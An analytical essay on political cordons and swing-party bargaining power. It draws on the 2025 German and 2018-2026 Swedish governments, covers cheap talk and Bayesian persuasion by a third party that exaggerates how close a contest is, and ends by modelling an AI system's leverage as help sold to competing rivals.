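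Parties also meet again after every election, so a bloc that breaks the agreement can expect its rival to start bidding too. Let $c$ be what a bloc expects from each term while the cordon holds, $d$ what it gets in the term when it breaks the cordon, and $p$ what it expects from each later term, when both blocs compete for the third party. Let $\delta$ be the weight that the bloc puts on the next term relative to this one. Keeping the agreement pays if

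$$\frac{c}{1-\delta} \ge d + \frac{\delta p}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \delta \ge \frac{d-c}{d-p}.$$

Suppose office is worth 100 and the third party asks for 30. Two evenly matched blocs that take turns in minority government expect 50 each per term. A bloc that breaks the cordon gets 70 that term. Afterward, each bloc governs half the time and gives the third party 30 whenever it governs, so it expects 35 per term. The cordon holds if the discount factor $\delta$ is at least 20/35, or about 0.57. If angry voters would reduce the bloc's payoff by another 15 in the term when it breaks the cordon, the threshold falls to 0.25.

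A bloc that expects to win only one election in ten gets 10 per term from the cordon. It would get 35 even if it had to compete for the third party, so the agreement is not worth keeping, however patient the bloc is. On this reasoning, the bloc that keeps losing should be the one to break the agreement.

Many cordons may survive because no party has yet had much to gain by breaking them. Van Spanje's doctoral research offers some support for this. Using two data sets, he found that other parties tended to boycott a far-right party when they didn't need its cooperation, and were even more likely to do so if it held anti-democratic views.

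### Recomputing power in the 2025 Bundestag

The German election of February 2025 gave the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) 208 seats, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) 152, the Social Democrats (SPD) 120, the Greens 85, the Left 64, and a party for the Danish minority 1. The quota was 316. Every other party refused to govern with the AfD. The CDU had also ruled out coalitions with the Left at a 2018 party conference.

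If no party refuses to work with another, the minimal winning coalitions are CDU/CSU with AfD, CDU/CSU with SPD, CDU/CSU with the Greens and the Left, and AfD with SPD plus either the Greens or the Left. The Danish minority's single member is a dummy, which leaves five players and 120 orders in which they can join a coalition. The CDU/CSU is pivotal in 48 of these orders, the AfD and the SPD in 28 each, and the Greens and the Left in 8 each.

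If everyone refuses the AfD, it comes off the list of players and the quota stays at 316. Only two of the minimal winning coalitions remain, the CDU/CSU with the SPD, and the CDU/CSU with both the Greens and the Left. If the CDU/CSU also refuses the Left, only its coalition with the SPD remains.

| Refusals in force | CDU/CSU | AfD | SPD | Greens | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
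| All refuse the AfD | 0.58 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| All refuse the AfD, and the CDU/CSU refuses the Left | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the CDU/CSU would deal with the AfD, and it refuses the Left | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

Excluding the AfD transfers its index of 0.23 to the other parties, mostly to the CDU/CSU, because no remaining majority is possible without that party. The CDU/CSU's refusal to work with the Left then undoes nearly half of that gain and doubles the SPD's index. The SPD gained nothing in the election, but it became indispensable because the CDU/CSU had ruled out both the AfD and the Left.

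The last row shows how much bargaining power the CDU/CSU loses by refusing the AfD. If it could choose between the AfD and the SPD, the SPD's index would fall from 1/2 to 1/6. In the core, the CDU/CSU would then keep the whole prize, because it could play the two parties against each other, whereas with both refusals in force any division with the SPD is stable. The actual cabinet was closer to Gamson's rule. The SPD had 37 percent of the coalition's seats and received 7 of the 18 cabinet posts (39 percent), including finance and defence.

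The third row assumes that the CDU/CSU won't join any government that includes the Left. Myerson's method of linking willing pairs would not capture this refusal, because the Greens could connect the two parties and the CDU/CSU's index would stay at 0.58. An analyst therefore has to find out whether a party refuses to negotiate with another or refuses to govern alongside it.

Who gains also depends on the quota. Amending the German constitution takes two thirds of the Bundestag, or 420 votes. Without the AfD, the CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens have 413, so they need the Left as well. Each of the four parties then has a veto and an index of 1/4. The cordon around the AfD therefore gives the Left, the smallest of the four, the most leverage for its size, although the CDU/CSU also refuses it as a partner. The CDU/CSU faced this problem in May 2025, when its leader, Friedrich Merz, fell six votes short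 in the first ballot for chancellor. Holding another ballot the same day required a two-thirds vote, so the CDU/CSU joined the SPD, the Greens and the Left in requesting the second ballot.

### Sweden, 2018 to 2026

Sweden shows how a cordon works between nearly equal blocs. The Sweden Democrats, an anti-immigration party with far-right roots, first entered parliament in 2010. In December 2014 they voted for the opposition's budget, and the Social Democratic prime minister, Stefan Löfven, announced an early election for the following March. Six parties then reached a deal that allowed him to cancel it. Van Spanje writes in *Onterecht opgelucht?* that their cordon had forced them to work together.

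| Election | Left-leaning parties | Centre-right parties | Sweden Democrats | Days to a new government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 144 | 143 | 62 | 134 |
| 2022 | 173 | 103 | 73 | 37 |
| 2026 | 176 | 111 | 62 | 82 |

The liberal Centre Party belongs to the centre-right in the first row and to the left-leaning group in the other two. A majority requires 175 of the 349 seats. Hürriyet Daily News' *Sweden faces political uncertainty after election thriller* (2026) gives the first two delays.

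In Sweden's 2018 election the two main blocs finished one seat apart, and any two of the three groups had a majority, so the Sweden Democrats had a power index of 1/3. But neither bloc would form a government with them, and neither wanted to govern with the other. The leverage that the Sweden Democrats couldn't use went to two smaller parties, the Centre Party and the Liberals, which had 51 seats between them. In January 2019 they left the centre-right alliance and agreed to let Löfven govern in return for a 73-point programme that included tax cuts and looser rules on rents.

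The Centre Party and the Liberals also insisted on a clause denying the socialist Left Party any influence over policy. But the four parties to the agreement had only 167 seats. Under Swedish rules, a candidate for prime minister succeeds unless at least 175 members vote against, and Löfven was approved with 153 against because the Left Party abstained. Its 28 votes would have defeated him. The Left Party used this leverage in June 2021, despite the clause, when it joined the Sweden Democrats, the Moderates and the Christian Democrats in a vote of no confidence over the rent plan, and Löfven's government fell. He returned two weeks later, after the Centre Party had given up the plan.

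The centre-right Moderates, who had lost in 2014 and 2018, gave way, as the repeated-game reasoning suggests. In 2022 the Moderates, the Christian Democrats and the Liberals, with 103 seats, formed a government that relied on the Sweden Democrats' 73. The Sweden Democrats were the largest of the four parties and supplied 41 percent of the majority's seats, yet they received no ministries. They got much of the policy they wanted on immigration and crime, and a place for their staff in the government's offices. The majority was 176 to 173, so any of the four parties could end it. The Liberals, with 16 seats, could therefore keep a party more than four times their size out of the cabinet.

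The Liberals dropped that refusal too in March 2026, when they agreed to accept Sweden Democrat ministers if the four parties won again. The parties lost by the same three-seat margin. The complete count gave the opposition 176 seats to their 173, according to Associated Press' *Sweden's left-leaning opposition wins a narrow majority in national election* (2026).

If the three left-wing parties (151 seats) and the three governing parties (111) each count as one player, the Centre Party's 25 seats gave it a power index of 1/6, the same as the Sweden Democrats with 62. The left had an index of 1/2 because it could reach a majority with any one of the other players. But the Centre Party opposed any government with ministers from the Left Party, and the Left Party would support a left-wing government only if it was included, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Sweden’s center-left leader loses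 PM vote* (2026).

The parliament, the Riksdag, then voted on three candidates for prime minister. The figures come from its notices *Nej till Magdalena Andersson (S) som statsminister* (2026), *Nej till Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist (C) som statsminister* (2026) and *Ulf Kristersson (M) godkändes som statsminister* (2026).

| Date | Candidate | For | Against | Abstained or absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
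| 15 October | Magdalena Andersson, Social Democrats | 99 | 248 | 2 |
| 3 November | Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist, Centre Party | 25 | 324 | 0 |
| 30 November | Ulf Kristersson, Moderates | 127 | 158 | 64 |

Andersson and Thand Ringqvist each got only their own party's votes. Kristersson won only because both the Centre Party changed sides and the Sweden Democrats abstained. The three left-wing parties cast 151 votes against him. He would have lost easily if the Sweden Democrats had joined them, and he would also have lost if 24 of the Centre Party's 25 members had. Only 7 Centre Party members voted against him, while 16 voted for him and 2 abstained.

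Thand Ringqvist called the new coalition her party's "third choice" but said it offered better conditions for business and a faster green transition (Xinhua, *Swedish parliament re-elects Kristersson as PM*, 2026). The political scientist Johannes Lindvall told the Associated Press that the Centre Party was unwilling to meet the Left Party's demands and agreed to join Kristersson after the Sweden Democrats dropped their demand for a place in the government (ABC News, *Sweden’s parliament hands Kristersson a new term*, 2026).

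The Centre Party's share of ministries was close to its share of the coalition's seats. Xinhua's *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (2026) puts the four governing parties at 136 seats, of which the Centre Party has 18 percent. It received 5 of the 25 ministries, or 20 percent, by the count in Demokraatti's *Ruotsi sai uuden porvarihallituksen* (2026), and Thand Ringqvist became deputy prime minister. The Christian Democrats also received 5 ministries, although they had 3 fewer seats and could not make a comparable threat to join the other side.

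The cordon against the Sweden Democrats now amounts only to a refusal to share the cabinet with them. The government is 39 seats short of a majority, and the Sweden Democrats can supply them. Their leader, Jimmie Åkesson, has promised to withdraw support if he doesn't get what he wants, according to Digi24's *Ulf Kristersson rămâne premierul Suediei*. The Centre Party opposed any formal cooperation with them. But Teige (2026) found in *Sweden’s Centre Tests Its Far-Right Red Line* that the proposed coalition agreement provided for budget talks with opposition parties and had no clause excluding the Sweden Democrats.

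The Sweden Democrats have the most leverage over the budget. The Riksdag scheduled the main budget vote for 9 December, according to Fakti.bg's *Kristersson presents government with a female majority*. Dagens PS's *Magdalena Andersson tänker inte avgå* reports that the Left Party's leader, Nooshi Dadgostar, said the three left-wing parties would present joint budget proposals and Kristersson might have to govern on a left-wing budget. If the Sweden Democrats abstained in a final vote between the left's budget and the government's, the left's would win by 151 to 136. By abstaining, a party can therefore influence a government that refuses to include it.

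### What exclusion does to a party's vote

Excluding a party might make voters see it as a wasted vote, or as the only honest opposition. Van Spanje and Van der Brug (2009), in *Being Intolerant of the Intolerant*, compared anti-immigration parties in countries such as Belgium and France, where established parties refused all collaboration, with those in Italy and Austria, where the parties entered government. They linked expert ratings to surveys of individual voters, covering 11 parties at four points in time. Whether exclusion reduced a party's vote depended on the institutional setting. However, other parties chose which ones to exclude, and may have based that choice partly on how those parties were doing.

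In a 2018 study, Van Spanje and Nan Dirk de Graaf found that established parties took votes from a rival by copying its policies only if they also isolated it. They reasoned that voters who care about immigration can then get the policy from a party able to carry it out. If the established parties also accept the rival as a partner, copying it may merely confirm that it was right.

Sweden doesn't fit this theory well. Van Spanje describes its parties as both isolating the Sweden Democrats and competing with one another in anti-immigration proposals, yet the Sweden Democrats rose from 12.9 percent of the vote in 2014 to 17.5 percent in 2018. They reached 20.5 percent in 2022, after the Moderates had stopped refusing to work with them. Their share fell for the first time in 2026, to 17.5 percent, after they had supported a government for four years. Responsibility for policy may have lost them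 more votes than isolation did, though one country's elections can't separate this effect from everything else that changed.

The Belgian record is just as uneven. The Vlaams Blok grew for 15 years under the cordon, reaching 24 percent of the Flemish vote in 2004. It refounded itself as Vlaams Belang and fell below 6 percent in 2014. Teun Pauwels attributed part of the early decline to voters who wanted results and saw that the party couldn't deliver them. By 2024 it had recovered to almost 23 percent, with the cordon still in place in the Flemish parliament.

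### When cordons break

A close vote can break a cordon within a day. In February 2020 the parliament of Thuringia, a German state, held a third ballot to elect its premier. The AfD's members abandoned their own candidate and voted for Thomas Kemmerich of the liberal FDP, which had 5 of the 90 seats. With the CDU's support as well, he won by 45 votes to 44. After protests across the country and pressure from his own party's national leader, he announced the next day that he would resign. The AfD was pivotal without anyone agreeing to deal with it, but the reaction of voters and other parties undid the result.

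The punishment was weaker in January 2025. Merz had promised the previous November to bring to a vote only proposals already agreed with the SPD and the Greens, so that the AfD couldn't supply an accidental majority. After a fatal knife attack in the Bavarian town of Aschaffenburg, he put a motion for stricter border controls to the Bundestag anyway, and it passed on 29 January by 348 votes to 345. The AfD cast 75 of the votes in favour, the first time its votes had carried a motion there.

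The motion wasn't binding, but a bill to restrict immigration followed two days later and failed by 338 to 349. Twelve CDU/CSU members didn't vote, enough to have changed the result. Large crowds demonstrated in many cities. The CDU/CSU still came first in the election three weeks later with 28.5 percent, slightly below its polls, while the Left rose from about 5 percent in the January polls to 8.8. Merz then formed a government with the SPD, as he had said he would, returning to the cordon his party had broken for one vote on immigration.

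A refused party's growth strains a cordon more steadily than any single vote does. In Thuringia's 2024 election the AfD won 32 of the 88 seats. The CDU, the SPD and a new left-wing party, the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance, formed a government with 44 seats, exactly half, and had to seek the Left's help for a majority. The AfD also holds more than a third of the seats, so it can block any decision that needs two thirds, even if the other parties refuse to work with it.

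Other parties' refusal cannot keep a party out of power if it reaches the quota alone. In October 2024, a list led by Vlaams Belang politician Guy D'haeseleer won 18 of the 35 council seats in the Belgian town of Ninove, and he became mayor without needing a partner.

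## How a third party can make a contest look closer than it is

Anyone in Ninove could count D'haeseleer's 18 seats, so nobody could have persuaded the other parties that he still needed a partner. But in wars, lawsuits and commercial races, rivals can only estimate the margin, and they base their offers to a third party on that estimate.

In the difference form with $k$ at 0.1, a third party with 10 units has a swing value of 0.04 when the leader is 40 units ahead. A rival who believes that the two sides are level estimates the swing value at 0.46, about eleven times too high. If the prize is worth 100 million, the rival would pay up to 46 million for help worth at most 4 million.

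A third party that wants this money has to exaggerate the trailer's strength to the leader and understate the leader's strength to the trailer. Suppose the leader has 120 units and the trailer has 80, and each knows its own strength but has to guess the other's. The leader will think the contest is level only if it believes the trailer has 120, and the trailer will think so only if it believes the leader has 80.

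| | Truth | What the leader must believe | What the trailer must believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's strength | 120 | 120 | 80 |
| Trailer's strength | 80 | 120 | 80 |
| Margin | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Swing value, difference form | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Swing value, simple ratio form | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.059 |

The last row shows that exaggeration helps the third party only in decisive contests. In the simple ratio form, the value of the third party's 10 units depends only on total strength, so exaggerating the rival's strength to frighten the leader makes those units look less useful.

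The third party can also exaggerate how uncertain the margin is. When one side seems clearly ahead, uncertainty makes the third party's help look more valuable. A claim that nobody knows who is ahead is also harder to disprove than a claim that the race is tied.

### Claims that nobody can verify

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it takes no money or effort and the receiver can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed an informed sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as their interests become more alike. An adviser whose interests differ slightly from the receiver's might therefore be believed when it says that the margin is under 20, but not when it says that the margin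 is 13.

A swing player wants the rival to buy its help whether or not the contest is close. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the contest is close and will buy only if the chance is at least 0.5. If some message persuaded the rival to buy, the swing player would send it every time. The rival would then learn nothing from it, so it would still put the chance at 0.3 and wouldn't buy. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) give this as a standard case in which every equilibrium is uninformative.

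An adviser with a stake in the decision can be more credible if it has something to gain whatever the truth is. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) gives the example of a think tank advising a lawmaker who can pass one of two reforms or neither. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if at least 75 percent sure it is the good one. The think tank gains 1 if the first reform passes, 2 if the second passes and nothing if neither does.

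Without advice, neither reform passes. The think tank does better by recommending the second reform whenever it is good and a third of the time when it is bad. A lawmaker who hears this recommendation is exactly 75 percent sure that the reform is good and passes it half the time. Either recommendation then earns the think tank 1 on average, so it has no reason to lie. A swing player would be in a similar position if it could also sell something, such as a cheaper service, to a rival in a lopsided contest.

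A second listener can also make an adviser more honest. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) describes a firm that wants bond raters to think it is very profitable and its union to think it is not. Neither would believe the firm in private, but both may believe a public statement, because a lie that helps the firm with one audience hurts it with the other. The leader and the trailer don't have this protection, because a swing player gains from both if they think the contest is close.

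Farrell and Gibbons also show how an adviser can profit from silence. In their example, a boss knows which of two employees will be promoted. If the chance of promotion is enough to keep each of them in the job, both stay as long as the boss reveals nothing, but the one who won't be promoted leaves once the boss tells them. Similarly, a swing player that knows the trailer has almost no chance may stay silent to keep the trailer bidding.

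In the experiments in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, adding a second listener changed what senders communicated as the theory predicted, and departures from it tended to disappear as subjects gained experience. But not every listener allows for an adviser's motives. *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests* (Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya, 2016) assumes an audience that takes evidence at face value, and cites research suggesting that some real audiences do. A third party could sell its help every time to a rival that takes its claims at face value.

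Lying can also harm the adviser, for example by damaging its reputation. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, advisers in this position exaggerate their claims. A rival who knows how much they usually exaggerate can correct for it, but an inexperienced one will overpay.

### A reporting rule the rival can check

A third party can do much better if it commits in advance to how it will investigate the margin and to reporting whatever it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow calculated the gain in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), using the example of a prosecutor who designs an investigation to persuade a judge. Their numbers also fit the rival who thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the contest is close and will buy only if that chance seems to be at least 0.5.

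The third party's best rule is to report "close" in every close contest and in 3/7 of the lopsided ones. The table gives the results for 100 contests.

| | Reports "close" | Reports "lopsided" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest is close | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| The contest is lopsided | 30 | 40 | 70 |

Half of the 60 contests reported as close really are, so the rival buys in all of them. If the third party always told the truth, the rival would buy in only 30, and with no report it would never buy. The rival knows the third party's reporting rule and still has no reason to ignore the report. But it gains nothing from the report, because it makes the right choice in 70 of the 100 contests, the same number as if it had never bought.

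The rival's beliefs must average out to the probability it started with. It puts the chance of a close contest at 0.5 in 60 cases out of 100 and at zero in the other 40, which averages 0.3. If 0.3 is the true frequency, the rival is right on average, however the third party designs its reports. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that rational updating places no other limit on the third party. In this example, the largest share of cases in which the rival buys is the starting chance divided by the chance it requires. A rival that required 0.75 would buy at most 40 percent of the time.

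The third party gains because the rival either buys or doesn't. Suppose instead that the rival's payment rises steadily with its belief that the contest is close, from 4 million if it is sure the contest is lopsided to 46 million if it is sure the contest is close. With no report, it pays 16.6 million. Under the best rule above, it pays 25 million in 60 percent of cases and 4 million in the rest, for the same average of 16.6 million. It overpays by 21 million in each lopsided contest reported as close and underpays by 21 million in each close one.

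Because the expected swing value rises in this way, a rational rival who pays exactly that amount can't lose on average to exaggeration. The threshold is 0.5 when the third party charges a fixed price of 25 million, because the help is worth that much at that belief. Persuasion is therefore most useful to a third party that charges a fixed price.

The rule works only if the rival can trust the third party to follow it. Kamenica and Gentzkow give real examples of such commitment, including medical researchers who must register a trial's design before enrolling patients. A swing player who privately assesses two armies has no comparable way to commit. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) notes that an adviser never does worse with commitment than with cheap talk, and suggests that this may give people a reason to build a reputation for honesty. In the example, commitment raises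 sales from zero to 60 percent, so a swing player might welcome an audit.

### How people respond when they think a race is close

Most of the evidence on perceived closeness comes from elections. In *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023) used daily records of postal votes in Geneva to study Swiss referendums. Turnout rose sharply right after a closer poll came out, and it had not been rising differently beforehand. The polls had larger effects in towns whose politics differed from the country's, where people could learn less about the national race from their neighbours. Close polls also raised the underdog's share of the vote, and under plausible assumptions the effects were large enough to change the results of important votes.

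American experiments give less consistent results. During the 2010 elections for governor, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues showed people polls that suggested either a close race or a lopsided one (*One in a Million*, 2020). People changed their beliefs about how close the race was but were no more likely to vote. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect on turnout, though Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of their evidence depends on how much the polls changed people's beliefs.

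Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, found that messages meant to make an election seem closer raised turnout. They argue that some earlier experiments confused the effect of closeness with the effect of the message's wording, because they compared messages about closeness with messages about something else.

The Swiss study is the strongest evidence that perceived closeness changes behaviour, because it follows real votes day by day. It is weaker evidence of how much a rival will offer for an ally. A single voter almost never decides an election, however close it looks, but a government that thinks it is about to lose a war has a lot to gain by acting. Gerber and colleagues found that people overestimated the chance of a very close election, so a third party may not need to do much to convince them that a contest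 is close.

A third party can also make a contest look closer without lying, by reporting each candidate's expected share of the vote instead of their chance of winning. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, found that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and reduced turnout. In an experiment described in their online summary of the same name, people were more certain of the winner after seeing a probability than after seeing the equivalent share of the vote. Pew Research Center's *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters* reports that very high or very low probabilities also reduced voting in an economic game.

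A third party can make a contest look closer than it is by quoting each side's strength instead of its odds of winning, because a small lead in votes can mean a large lead in the odds. In the contest between 120 and 80 units, the leader has 60 percent of the strength but a 98 percent chance of winning. A rival needs the odds to judge what the third party's help is worth.

Rivals who misjudge a contest also change how hard they fight. *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) models players who are wrong about their own ability. In the model, overrating yourself has the same effect as underrating your opponent, which is what the third party wants the trailer to do. If two players are otherwise equal, a moderately overconfident one makes more effort than its opponent, but a very overconfident one makes less because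 it thinks it has almost won. A third party should therefore not encourage the trailer too much, since a trailer that thinks it is comfortably ahead won't pay much for help either.

A leader that fears losing may spend money on its own strength instead of paying the third party. When $k$ is 0.1, one more unit of strength raises a side's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points in a level contest but by less than 0.2 points at a margin of 40. If the leader can replace the third party's support for 10 million, convincing it that the contest is level raises the most it should pay the third party from 4 million to 10 million. Without that alternative, the most it should pay would rise to 46 million.

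### The British naval scare of 1909

Britain had the world's strongest navy in 1909, and Germany was building ships to catch up. H. H. Mulliner ran the Coventry Ordnance Works, which made heavy naval guns and had received few orders from the Admiralty. From 1906 he repeatedly warned the government that the German arms maker Krupp was expanding so quickly that Germany could finish battleships well ahead of its published schedule. Ministers heard him in person in March 1909, and later that month the government told the House of Commons that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts, the newest type of battleship, by the spring of 1912. Germany turned out to have nine by then. The opposition and much of the press demanded that Britain start eight new dreadnoughts in 1909 instead of four, and in July the government agreed to build all eight.

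Mulliner's customer was the leader, so he had to exaggerate the strength of the trailer. But he couldn't threaten to work for Germany, so he was a supplier and not a swing player. His influence on the decision is also uncertain. He claimed a large part in it in letters to *The Times*, but the Admiralty had reports from other sources, and Germany really had placed some contracts early. He didn't profit much, since he lost his job within about a year. His company then began to receive large naval orders.

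The British could count ships in German yards but couldn't easily tell how soon each would be ready. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, suggested that the two navies let each other's attachés see how far construction had progressed. Germany didn't take up the idea, so Britain kept relying on estimates, including some from people who sold guns.

### What rivals can check

The best protection is an estimate that the third party can't influence. Suppose the rival, which buys only if the chance of a close contest is at least 0.5, has a private test that is right 80 percent of the time. With the test alone, it would buy in 38 contests out of 100. The third party does best by sending an emphatic report in about 17 contests and a weaker one in the rest. The emphatic report is right 80 percent of the time, which is enough to persuade the rival to buy whatever its test shows. After a weaker report,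 the rival buys only if its test also points to a close contest. These reports raise sales from 38 to 43, compared with 60 when the rival had no test.

What a rival's adviser is paid for can matter more than how much it is paid. Lipnowski and Ravid model a broker who earns a fee in proportion to how much an investor trades. In the best equilibrium for both, the broker tells the investor only whether to hold more or less than a certain amount, and that amount doesn't depend on the fee. A lower fee saves the investor money but doesn't buy better information. A rival should therefore get its estimate of the margin from someone whose pay doesn't depend on the margin and who isn't selling help.

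If nobody neutral is available, the rival can hear from advisers with opposite interests. For example, if a gunmaker has warned a government about a foreign navy, the government could ask its finance ministry to argue the other side. Skaperdas and colleagues find that when evidence is easier to find for the true side, how much the two advocates choose to spend can increase that side's advantage.

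The two rivals can also compare what the third party told them. If the leader with 120 units learns that the third party told the trailer the leader had only 80, it knows the third party lied, without having to reveal its real strength. But each rival has reasons to mislead the other. The leader wants the trailer to give up, and the trailer wants to look strong enough to be worth a settlement, so a written report is better evidence than a rival's account of a conversation.

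A simpler rule requires the third party to give both rivals the same written estimate of both strengths. Any estimate that shows a tie must be wrong about at least one rival, and that rival will notice. The third party could still fool the leader by claiming that each side has 120 units, but the trailer would see that its own figure was wrong. If it believed the leader's figure, it would bid no more than 4 million. The third party could then count on only about 4 million from the leader, who would have no higher bid to beat.

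## Where a weighted vote misdescribes help from an AI system

Even rivals with honest estimates of each other's strength need a way to work out how much leverage a third party has. The simplest method is to treat the contest as a weighted vote, but political scientists have argued since the 1990s about how well that describes even real voting. It describes help from an AI system less well than it describes a party's votes.

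### The dispute over the indices

Garrett and Tsebelis argued in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999) that power indices either ignore what each government wants or include it in ways that give unstable and misleading results. They also objected that the indices leave out procedure, especially who has the right to make proposals. In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999), they added that giving every possible state of the world the same probability makes the results depend on how the analyst divides the world into states.

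Garrett and Tsebelis based part of their case on a calculation for the Council of Ministers, in which the rescaled Banzhaf indices of four Mediterranean governments added up to about 0.32 if they voted separately, but only 0.25 if they always voted together. They asked why the four would form a bloc. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, replied that the rescaled index shows only a share of the total, and that the total changes when members merge. Without rescaling, the bloc's index is 0.355, while the four separate indices add up to 0.325, although influence doesn't add up in this way.

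A more damaging objection is that real elections do not fit the Banzhaf index's assumption that each vote is a coin toss. If a million people each tossed a coin to choose between two parties, the parties would nearly always finish within 0.2 percentage points of each other, and the typical gap would halve each time the electorate quadrupled. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) compares this prediction with state results in American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, where quadrupling the number of voters narrowed the gap by only about a fifth. The gap also shrank much more slowly than predicted in elections for state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national parliaments.

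Gelman and colleagues attribute the error to swings in opinion that move many voters the same way. To test this, they took the presidential vote in each congressional district, shifted each year's results so that the country split evenly, and grouped the districts at random into artificial states. This removed national, regional and state swings, and the gap then shrank almost exactly as coin tossing predicts.

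The assumption of random voting therefore overstates the chance of a close result in a large electorate, and so the power of each voter there. This undermines Banzhaf's claim that a New Yorker had 3.312 times the voting power of someone elsewhere. When Gelman and colleagues used election forecasts instead, the chance of casting a deciding vote hardly varied with the size of the state, and was slightly higher for voters in the smallest states. They conclude that giving each state or country votes in proportion to its population is roughly fair, contrary to Penrose's square-root rule.

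Felsenthal and Machover defend the indices as a way to judge voting rules, not to forecast votes. Governments and alliances change, so the designers of a constitution should assess a rule without regard to who governs or which countries are allied at the time. Britain and Spain, for example, may be far apart on fishing but close on another issue. An index then provides a benchmark to compare with a country's actual power.

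Gelman and colleagues agree that a rule should ignore passing alliances. For example, nobody suggests giving Utah extra electoral votes because it is far from the political centre. But they see no reason to ignore a pattern that appeared in every system they examined. Leech justified counting all voting combinations equally by arguing that every voter has the same right to choose. Gelman and colleagues answer that voters with equal rights can still tend to vote alike, which makes some combinations more likely than others.

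The economist Max Albert dismissed the voting power approach as measurement without theory, because it isn't empirical. *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis* (2003), a set of replies by Felsenthal and others, objects that his argument would also let political scientists ignore probability theory. The objection is fair, but sound mathematics can still give the wrong answer about elections if its assumptions don't fit them.

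For a written voting rule, the defence of the indices is convincing against Garrett and Tsebelis, but weaker against Gelman and colleagues, because a designer who wants a fair rule needs its average effects to be right. The defence helps little with an AI system, because two companies or governments competing for the system's help have no constitution to judge, and the system's leverage depends on facts that the indices leave out.

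### Comparing what happened with what could have happened

*Strategic Power Revisited* (Napel and Widgrén, 2002) proposes a measure for both kinds of analysis. It compares the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome" that would have followed if a player had acted differently or wanted something different. The difference between the two is the player's power on that occasion. Averaging it over many possible situations gives an index, and the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices are special cases.

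In one example, an agenda setter proposes a policy between 0 and 1, and four of five voters must accept it or the policy stays at 0. Everyone's favourite policy falls at random between 0 and 1. If the setter's favourite moves slightly, the outcome moves on average 0.625 times as far, compared with 0.15 times for a voter's favourite. By this measure, the right to propose gives the setter about four times a voter's power, which supports the complaint that the older indices leave out procedure.

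An earlier index by Bernard Steunenberg and colleagues measured how close outcomes came, on average, to what a player wanted, which confuses influence with luck. Napel and Widgrén illustrate the problem with a group of boys whose leader proposes what to do each afternoon. The leader's little brother has no vote but shares many of the leader's tastes, so this index would rank him above the boys who do vote. Similarly, an AI system isn't powerful just because the side it helps usually wins.

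### Help that multiplies or duplicates

In the assembly of 99, the small party's 2 votes add the same amount to either bloc. An AI system may instead make everyone on a side more productive, so its help grows with the size of the side. Suppose it adds 10 percent to the strength of whichever rival uses it, and each rival has 100 units. In the simple ratio form, its swing value is 0.048, the same as for 10 added units. If both rivals grow to 1,000 units, the 10 percent is still worth 0.048, but 10 added units are worth only 0.005. A fixed weight of 10 units would therefore understate the system's leverage in a larger contest.

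Closeness also matters more when help multiplies a rival's strength instead of adding to it. In the simple ratio form, 10 added units are worth the same at any margin. A 10 percent gain is worth 0.048 when the rivals are equally strong, 0.043 when their strengths are 130 and 70, and 0.031 when they are 160 and 40, because a given change in the odds has the largest effect on the chance of winning when the odds are even.

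Duplicated help has the opposite effect. Suppose rival A already has a similar system that does most of the same work, so a second one adds 2 units instead of 10. In the difference form with $k$ at 0.1, the swing value for level rivals falls from 0.46 to 0.28. If rival B has a similar system too, it falls to 0.10. A fixed weight of 10 would overstate the leverage in both cases. When only A has a similar system, A's own gain accounts for 5 of the 28 percentage points, and the other 23 are the loss A avoids by keeping the second system away from B.

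To allow for both effects, an analyst should estimate each rival's strength with and without the system and put those four figures into a contest success function, because a single weight for the system can't replace them.

### One system on both sides

A party can't vote with two opposing blocs on the same bill, but an AI developer can run many copies of one model at once, so two rivals may use the same system. The table shows A's chance of winning in the difference form when $k = 0.1$ and help is worth 10 units to whoever receives it.

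| Who receives the help | Rivals level | A ahead by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 73% | 95% |
| B only | 27% | 73% |
| Both | 50% | 88% |
| Neither | 50% | 88% |

If both rivals receive the same help from an AI system, it has no effect on the result, so an index that treats the system as a swing player overstates its influence. The rivals may still pay a great deal for it. If they are evenly matched and only B has the system, A can raise its chance of winning from 27 to 50 percent by getting it too. If the prize is worth 100 million to each, each would pay up to 23 million to match the other, even though their chances would then be the same as if neither had the system.

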